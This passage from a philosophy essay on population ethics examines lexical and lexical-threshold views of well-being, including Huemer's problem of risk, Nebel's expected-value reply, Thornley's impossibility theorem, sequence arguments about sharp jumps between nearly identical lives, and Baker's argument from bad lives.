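Nebel considers risk the most serious problem for lexical views. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, imagines a donor who can either relieve poverty, which would certainly help many people whose lives are barely worth living, or support an art school, which might produce a masterpiece. Parfit's perfectionism implies that the donor should support the school if it is certain to produce one. Huemer asks what the donor should do if the probability is lower, and considers three answers:

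- The donor should support the school at any probability above zero. Since almost anyone has some tiny chance of producing a masterpiece, all charitable money should then go to art.
- The donor should relieve poverty at any probability below one, as long as enough people benefit. The priority of masterpieces then never affects a real decision, because no donation is certain to produce one.
- The donor should support the school only if the probability is above some fixed level. Now suppose two artists each need $10,000, and each has a probability just below that level. It would be wrong to support the first and wrong to support the second, but the chance that at least one succeeds is above the level, so the donor should support both.

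Huemer concludes that the simplest solution is to give up lexical priority. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues instead that theories with lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations.

Nebel's reply uses expected values. He multiplies each part of an outcome's value by the outcome's probability, adds up the results and compares the totals, which are pairs, by the lexical-threshold view. An act is permissible if and only if no alternative has greater expected value. Suppose each of two projects has a 50% chance of creating eleven excellent lives. Each project is then worth (55, 0). A rival project that is certain to create 550 or more mediocre lives is incommensurable with either one, so a donor may choose the rival over a single project. The two projects together are worth (110, 0), which is better than any number of mediocre lives, so a donor choosing between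 funding both and giving everything to the rival must fund both.

This avoids the paradox about the two artists, because it is never wrong to support either project. But it can still seem odd that the donor must fund both projects when she has no duty to fund either alone. Nebel compares this to a promise to give two children a cookie each. If you eat one of the cookies, you have already broken the promise, and eating the other may not be a further wrong. Similarly, a donor who skips the first project has acted wrongly, and may do nothing worse by skipping the second.

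The comparison fails if the donor can divide the money. Suppose each half of it can either fund one project or create 1,000 mediocre lives. She then has three options:

- Fund both projects: (110, 0).
- Fund one project and the rival: (55, 1,000).
- Give everything to the rival: (0, 2,000).

The second option is incommensurable with each of the others. Only the third is worse than an alternative, since it scores 110 less than the first on the important part. So the donor does nothing wrong by skipping one project, as long as she funds the other. This makes the theory less demanding than Nebel suggests, but also means the broken promise is the wrong model. If she skips the first project and then considers only the remaining options, skipping the second does not seem worse either. Two choices that each seem acceptable lead to the one option she should have avoided, as in the eleven replacements.

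Nebel's other comparison, to a case from Warren Quinn, fits better. Quinn imagined a person who receives $10,000 each time he accepts a negligible increase in pain. Accepting any one increase may be rational, but accepting enough of them is not. A donor can avoid the same problem by planning all her gifts together.

Planning is harder when several people are involved. Huemer raises this problem for theories that limit the total risk from a series of acts. If a jury must count the risks that other juries have taken, the required standard of proof rises with every trial. If it counts only its own, different juries need different standards. A similar problem arises for two donors who can each fund one project. Each may fund the rival project instead, but together they produce (0, 2,000) when they could have produced (110, 0). Ordinary totalism avoids this problem, because each donor can see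 which gift adds more to the total, whatever the other does.

The theory also seems too permissive about very small chances. A one-in-a-billion chance of eleven excellent lives is worth (0.00000011, 0), and no number of mediocre lives is better than that. The standard lexical ordering would require the donor to take this chance, whereas Nebel's view only permits her to. Nebel admits that even this is hard to accept, but points out that in practice small benefits to many people also have some chance of leading to important benefits.

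Nebel adds that tiny probabilities cause trouble for everyone who maximises expected value. Suppose a demon will either torture 10³⁰¹ people or flip a coin until it lands heads, up to some maximum number of flips. If the coin first lands heads on flip m, the demon tortures 2ᵐ people. If every flip lands tails, he tortures twice as many as he would have for heads on the last flip. The coin seems much better, since it leads to fewer victims unless it lands tails about a thousand times in a row. But each possible flip adds one person to the expected number of victims, so if the maximum is high enough, the coin is worse in expectation. The example shows that other views share the problem, but it doesn't make the verdicts of lexical views about tiny chances any more plausible.

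### Thornley's theorem

On the standard lexical view, slight steps do not connect every pair of welfare levels, so the view avoids Arrhenius's theorem. Thornley (2021), in *The impossibility of a satisfactory population prospect axiology (independently of finite fine-grainedness)*, shows that this response fails for prospects, in which outcomes have probabilities, because probabilities can change by steps as small as we like even if welfare has gaps.

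One of Arrhenius's conditions implies that if one person loses slightly, raising enough worse-off people to that person's new level makes up for the loss. Thornley replaces the slight loss with a slight increase in the probability of a loss, possibly a large one. Suppose one person has an autonomous life, and we add 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to the probability that she will have only sensory pleasure instead. If a coin with that probability of landing heads had been flipped a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, it would almost certainly never have landed heads. It is hard to deny that enough extra pleasure for enough other people would make up for this added risk.

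But if we accept this trade, we can repeat it 10¹⁰⁰ times, with new beneficiaries each time. The person is then certain to lose her autonomous life, and by transitivity the others' extra pleasure makes up for her loss, which lexical views deny. Thornley revises another of Arrhenius's conditions in the same way and proves that no ranking of prospects satisfies the full set. The theorem does not assume completeness, so allowing incommensurability does not by itself avoid the result.

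Lexical-threshold totalism violates the condition about small risks to one person. Adding the risk lowers the expected important total, so the new prospect is never at least as good as the old one, however many people benefit. But if enough people benefit, the new prospect is not worse. A defender could therefore accept the weaker condition that a small added risk does not make things worse if it comes with enough extra pleasure. Thornley's proof fails with this condition, because a series of changes can make things worse overall even if no single change does. The defender must still hold that no amount of pleasure, for any number of people, fully makes up for a risk of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to one person.

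## The objection from sharp jumps between nearly identical lives

An older objection to lexical views, the sequence argument, applies even when nothing is uncertain. It starts with a finite sequence of lives, x₁ to xₙ, that runs from an excellent life to a mediocre one. Each life is slightly worse than the one before, perhaps because it has one second less of friendship or one second more of pain. If enough excellent lives are better than any number of mediocre ones, then somewhere in the sequence, it seems, enough lives of one kind must be better than any number of the nearly identical lives that come next. Critics find that absurd and conclude that excellent lives are not weakly superior to mediocre ones.

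### Where the jump comes from

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz proved that, given transitivity and completeness, if x₁ is weakly superior to xₙ, then some life in the sequence is weakly superior to the next. Suppose ten billion x₁ lives are better than any number of xₙ lives. Now compare the ten billion with populations of x₂ lives:

- If the ten billion are better than any number of x₂ lives, x₁ is weakly superior to x₂, and we have found the jump.
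- If they are not better than, say, twenty billion x₂ lives, then by completeness the twenty billion are at least as good as the ten billion. By transitivity, the twenty billion are better than any number of xₙ lives, so x₂ is weakly superior to xₙ.

If we haven't found the jump yet, we repeat the comparison with x₂ and x₃, and so on. The sequence is finite, so we must find the jump, at the latest between the last two lives.

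Separability makes the jump larger. Jensen's proof shows that weak superiority then becomes strong superiority, so at some step in the sequence a single life is better than any number of slightly worse ones. Suppose a sequence has 100 steps, and at every step a thousand of the worse lives are at least as good as one of the better lives. With separability, we can replace each life with a thousand at the next level, at every step. Then 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, mediocre lives are at least as good as one excellent life. To avoid this result, there must be at least one step where no number of the worse lives is at least as good as one of the better lives.

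Without separability, the jump can be smaller. Suppose n copies of good A are worth 15 − 5/n, n copies of B are worth 12 − 4/n, and n copies of C are worth 9 − 4/n.

| Good | One copy | Two copies | Five copies | Never reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12.5 | 14 | 15 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 11.2 | 12 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 8.2 | 9 |

One A is better than any number of Cs, so A is strongly superior to C. But three Bs, worth about 10.7, are better than one A, and five Cs are better than one B, so A is not strongly superior to B, nor B to C. Separability fails here. If it held, we could replace each of the three Bs with five Cs, and fifteen Cs would be better than one A, but they are worth only about 8.7. A is still weakly superior to B, and B to C, since two As are worth more than any number of Bs, and two Bs more than any number of Cs.

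Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that we can build such a sequence whenever one thing is better than another and weakly but not strongly superior to it. One example starts with ten billion excellent lives, removes one at a time until one is left, and then replaces that life with a mediocre one. The original population is better than any number of mediocre lives. But no population in the sequence is better than any number of copies of the next, because three copies of a slightly smaller population contain more excellent lives. If "discontinuity" means strong superiority, this refutes Jesper Ryberg's claim that a discontinuity between the ends of a sequence requires one between neighbours.

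Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest that alleged superiorities may disappear on reflection, or that superiority may not require a radical difference in value. In the example, A is weakly superior to B, though one A is worth only a little more than one B. A good can even be weakly superior to another that is worth more per copy. If one copy of a good is worth 3 and its total value approaches 10 as copies are added, it is weakly superior to a good whose first copy is worth 4 but whose total approaches 5. In *Millian Superiorities*, they said they could not agree on which lesson to draw. Ten years later they suggested that the answer may vary, with the jump harder to accept between slightly different intensities of pleasure than between lives that contain several kinds of good.

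The second lesson is little help to Nebel or the later Parfit. It makes the jump look modest only because extra copies lose value, and neither of them accepts this about lives. If separability and completeness both hold, one life is better than any number of nearly identical but slightly worse lives, which is hard to call a modest difference.

### Incommensurable neighbours

The proof uses completeness to infer that the twenty billion x₂ lives are at least as good as the ten billion x₁ lives. But the two populations may be incommensurable. Nebel concludes that a totalist who rejects completeness can deny that any life in the sequence is even weakly superior to its neighbour.

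His own lexical-threshold formula doesn't allow this. With the earlier thresholds (Δ = 100 and δ = 1,000), suppose a life worth (1, 50) comes just before one worth (0, 50) in the sequence. One (1, 50) life is incommensurable with two or more (0, 50) lives, so it is not strongly superior. But 101 of the (1, 50) lives are better than any number of (0, 50) lives, because they are ahead by 101 on the important part, which exceeds Δ. Any sequence from excellent to mediocre lives has a step where the important part falls from above zero to zero or below, and the life just before that step is weakly superior to the life just after it.

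Other lexical views can avoid this jump. Suppose two rankings both put enough excellent lives above any number of mediocre ones, but one has its jump early in the sequence and the other has it late. Suppose also that one population is better than another only if it is better on both rankings. Enough excellent lives are then better than any number of mediocre ones. But at the early step, one ranking puts a single life above any number of the slightly worse lives that come next, while the other lets enough of those lives outweigh it. The single life and a large enough number of the slightly worse lives are therefore incommensurable, and the same happens at the late step.

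This unusual kind of incommensurability is called radical. It holds between lives of kind x and lives of kind y if, for some number k, every population of k or more x lives is incommensurable with every sufficiently large population of y lives. Toby Handfield and Wlodek Rabinowicz proved a result that Baker states as follows. Given transitivity, a better good is weakly superior to a worse one, radically incommensurable with it, or exchangeable with it. Two goods are exchangeable if enough of either outweighs any given amount of the other. If every pair of neighbours were exchangeable, the two ends of the sequence would be too, which a lexical view denies. A lexical view without weak superiority between neighbours must therefore accept radical incommensurability between some of them.

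In *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, Thornley explains why radical incommensurability is a serious drawback. Suppose two jobs pay the same, but one requires 40 hours a week and the other 39 hours and 59 minutes. The longer job is worse. Raising its pay might make the two jobs incommensurable, but raising it enough would make the longer job better. Under radical incommensurability, by contrast, adding lives to a worse population can make it incommensurable with another but never better, even if the lives in the two populations differ by only a second of pain. Rabinowicz has argued that this is acceptable if we understand incommensurability in terms of which preferences are fitting. Still, the familiar examples of incommensurability give little support to such an extreme kind.

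Separability and transitivity imply, even without completeness, that every lexical view must accept strong noninferiority between some neighbours in the sequence. That is, no number of the slightly worse lives is better than one life of the kind before. Nebel's second reply concerns this remaining jump.

### Is the argument a heap paradox?

The heap paradox starts from the premise that removing one grain of sand from a heap always leaves a heap. Applied often enough, the premise implies that a single grain is a heap. Nebel argues that the sequence argument depends on a similar premise: if a life in the sequence is weakly superior to xₙ, so is the next life.

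Critics don't usually state this premise, but it follows from their claim that no life is strongly noninferior to its neighbour. Suppose a million x₅ lives are better than any number of xₙ lives. If x₅ is not strongly noninferior to x₆, then by separability and transitivity some number of x₆ lives is better than the million x₅ lives. Those x₆ lives are then better than any number of xₙ lives, so x₆ is weakly superior to xₙ too. Repeating the step would make xₙ weakly superior to itself.

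If the lives weakly superior to xₙ are exactly the excellent ones, the premise implies that any life next to an excellent one is also excellent. This clearly does not hold across the whole sequence, although it is vague where excellence ends. On most theories of vagueness that keep classical logic, there is a last excellent life, though nobody can say which it is. Nebel finds the jump in value not much harder to believe than a last excellent life. Those who solve heap paradoxes by weakening classical logic can apply the same solution here.

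Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, tentatively gave the same diagnosis of the sequences that Rachels and Temkin use against transitivity.

In a note to his 1986 essay, Parfit denied that his argument for the repugnant conclusion was a heap paradox. The steps in a heap paradox seem to make no difference, whereas each of his steps was supposed to make things better. The sequence argument also relies on improvements, since it holds that enough of the slightly worse lives would always be better. But its claims about these improvements together imply the premise about weak superiority, which does have the form of a heap paradox. So Parfit's distinction does not by itself defeat Nebel's reply.

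A stronger objection, which Thornley credits to Handfield and Rabinowicz, is that vagueness about where the jump occurs doesn't remove it. There is still some life that no number of nearly identical lives can outweigh. Nebel answers that ordinary morality also gives great weight to vague conditions. It may be wrong to take one innocent person's organs to save two people but obligatory to do so to save a million, and no exact number marks the change. Yet near that boundary the reasons on each side are almost balanced, so it matters little where the boundary lies. In the sequence of lives, vagueness explains why we can't find the jump, but it doesn't explain why enough slightly worse lives should outweigh a life on one side of it when no number can outweigh a life on the other.

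### Are the steps really slight?

Carlson and Thomas question whether finitely many slight steps connect an excellent life to a mediocre one. Thornley points out that a step can be slight because it makes little difference to how good the life is, or because it makes little difference to what happens in it. It is hard to deny that we could turn an excellent life into a mediocre one by removing one second of music or conversation at a time and adding seconds of pain. But a defender can say that one of those seconds makes a large difference to welfare, because without it the life is no longer meaningful or autonomous.

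Thornley replies that this only hides the difficulty. No number of lives that differ from the first life by a second of pain would be better than it. A defender can add that it is vague which second ends a person's autonomy. The two replies work better together, because the loss of autonomy explains why the boundary matters and vagueness explains why no single second seems to mark it. But they work only if some good disappears somewhere in the sequence, and in some sequences none does.

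### The border between good and bad lives

Thornley also argues that giving up lexical views would not remove the problem. Archimedean views hold that any number of good lives is better than any number of bad ones. A long, turbulent life whose great joys just outweigh its miseries can be made bad by adding one second of pain at a time. By the same reasoning as before, some life in this sequence must be strongly noninferior to the next. If completeness holds, one such life is better than any number of lives with one more second of pain.

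An Archimedean can reply that this is not strange, since the jump occurs exactly where lives stop being good. But it seems absurd that one second could turn such a long and eventful life from good to neutral or bad. If the Archimedean gives up completeness to avoid this, some lives are imprecisely neutral, and adding one makes the new population incommensurable with the original.

Another strange result is that, for any heaven and any hell, some number of these neutral lives is neither worse than the heaven nor better than the hell. A population of neutral lives is incommensurable with an empty world. If we slightly improve one life in that population, we can keep the two sides incommensurable by adding enough neutral lives to the other side. Thornley assumes that this always works for some gradual sequence from good lives to bad ones. By repeating the step, we can raise every life in the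 first population until it is better than any heaven we choose, with the two sides still incommensurable. We can also lower the lives in the same way until the population is worse than any hell.

The two jumps are parallel, but they differ in importance. On an ordinary totalist view, the lives on either side of zero might be worth 0.001 and −0.001. Replacing the first with the second loses only 0.002, which a small benefit to someone else can make up for. On a lexical view, replacing a life just above the jump with its neighbour may be a loss that no amount of trivial good fully makes up for. Thornley's dilemma therefore weakens the sequence argument as a reason to prefer Archimedean views, but defenders of lexical views still have more to explain.

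### Baker's argument from bad lives

Baker's *Non-Archimedean population axiologies* (*Economics and Philosophy*, published online in 2024 and in print in 2025) applies the sequence argument to lives that contain only pain. The sequence starts with a fairly long, agonising life and ends with a one-second life of barely noticeable pain. Each step either shortens the life by half a second or makes the pain slightly less intense.

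Many people who reject the repugnant conclusion also reject its negative counterpart, that for any number of horrible lives, some number of barely bad lives would be worse. To avoid this negative conclusion while keeping separability and transitivity, a lexical view must accept a jump somewhere in the sequence of painful lives, where even ten billion of the slightly less painful lives would not be worse than one of the slightly more painful ones. Baker thinks this is plainly false. He considers the reply that a small change in intensity might turn agony into a different type of pain, but doubts that this could make a large enough difference. The best defence of jumps between good lives does not apply here, because these painful lives contain no autonomy or friendship to lose.

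Baker gives two reasons why Thornley's parallel doesn't excuse this jump. First, a jump between bad and neutral lives follows from the general principle that no amount of something bad is better than any amount of something that isn't bad, but no similar principle explains a jump between two bad lives. Second, Baker argues that the most plausible lexical views reject completeness and so need at least two jumps between bad lives. Jensen had objected that this creates a zone of incommensurability in which the differences in value between lives seem to disappear. Baker's second reason doesn't apply to Nebel's formula, which can put a single jump of weak superiority where the important part rises from below zero to zero.

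Someone could give up the lexical view of bad lives and keep it only for good ones, which Baker calls the Rosy View. He argues that this leads to the Repugnant Elitist Conclusion: some number of excellent lives, together with any number of horrible lives, would be a good population, meaning better than no population at all. With ten billion as the number of excellent lives, the derivation is as follows:

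1. Ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of mediocre lives.
2. For any number of barely bad lives, there is a number of mediocre lives that would make the whole population good.
3. By separability, replacing those mediocre lives with the ten billion excellent ones makes the population better. So ten billion excellent lives and any number of barely bad lives are good together.
4. For any number of horrible lives, some number of barely bad lives would be worse.
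5. By separability again, replacing those barely bad lives with the horrible ones makes the population better. So ten billion excellent lives and any number of horrible lives are good together.

On the Rosy View, even one excellent life is enough to prevent a population from being bad. If one excellent life and a thousand horrible ones were bad, then ten billion excellent lives and ten trillion horrible ones would be bad too, which contradicts the conclusion that this larger population is not bad. In terms of Nebel's pairs, the Rosy View treats the suffering in horrible lives as a trivial loss. Nebel avoids this by making the important part of the pair negative for horrible lives.

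That leaves two other positions, both of which accept a jump in the painful sequence:

- The Somber View is lexical only about bad lives, and so accepts the original repugnant conclusion. Enough horrible lives make any population bad, however many excellent lives it contains. Baker finds this fairly plausible in itself. But since the future will probably contain many horrible lives, the view tends to favour painless extinction. It also implies that one horrible life and ten trillion excellent ones would not be a good population.
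- Heavy Tails is lexical about both good and bad lives, and lets excellent and horrible lives outweigh each other. Baker considers it the most plausible of the three. But it implies that some number of excellent lives would be good together with any number of barely bad lives, and that one excellent life with ten trillion barely bad ones would not be bad.

Nebel's theory is a version of Heavy Tails. With the earlier figures, eleven excellent lives plus any number N of barely bad lives at (0, −1) have a total value of (110, −N). This is better than (0, 0), so eleven flourishing people would make up for 10¹⁰⁰ people whose lives are not worth living.

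Baker also considers denying the second step of the derivation, so that one barely bad life with any number of mediocre lives is incommensurable with an empty world. This blocks the Repugnant Elitist Conclusion, but Baker finds it poorly motivated, since each mediocre life is supposed to make the world better. Heavy Tails would also still imply that enough excellent lives make up for any number of barely bad ones, because some number of horrible lives is worse than any number of barely bad ones, and enough excellent lives outweigh those horrible lives. The Rosy View fares better with this change, though it still implies the negative repugnant conclusion. Totalists like Nebel can't make the change, because two mediocre lives at (0, 1) and one barely bad life at (0, −1) add up to (0, 1), which is greater than the total for an empty world.
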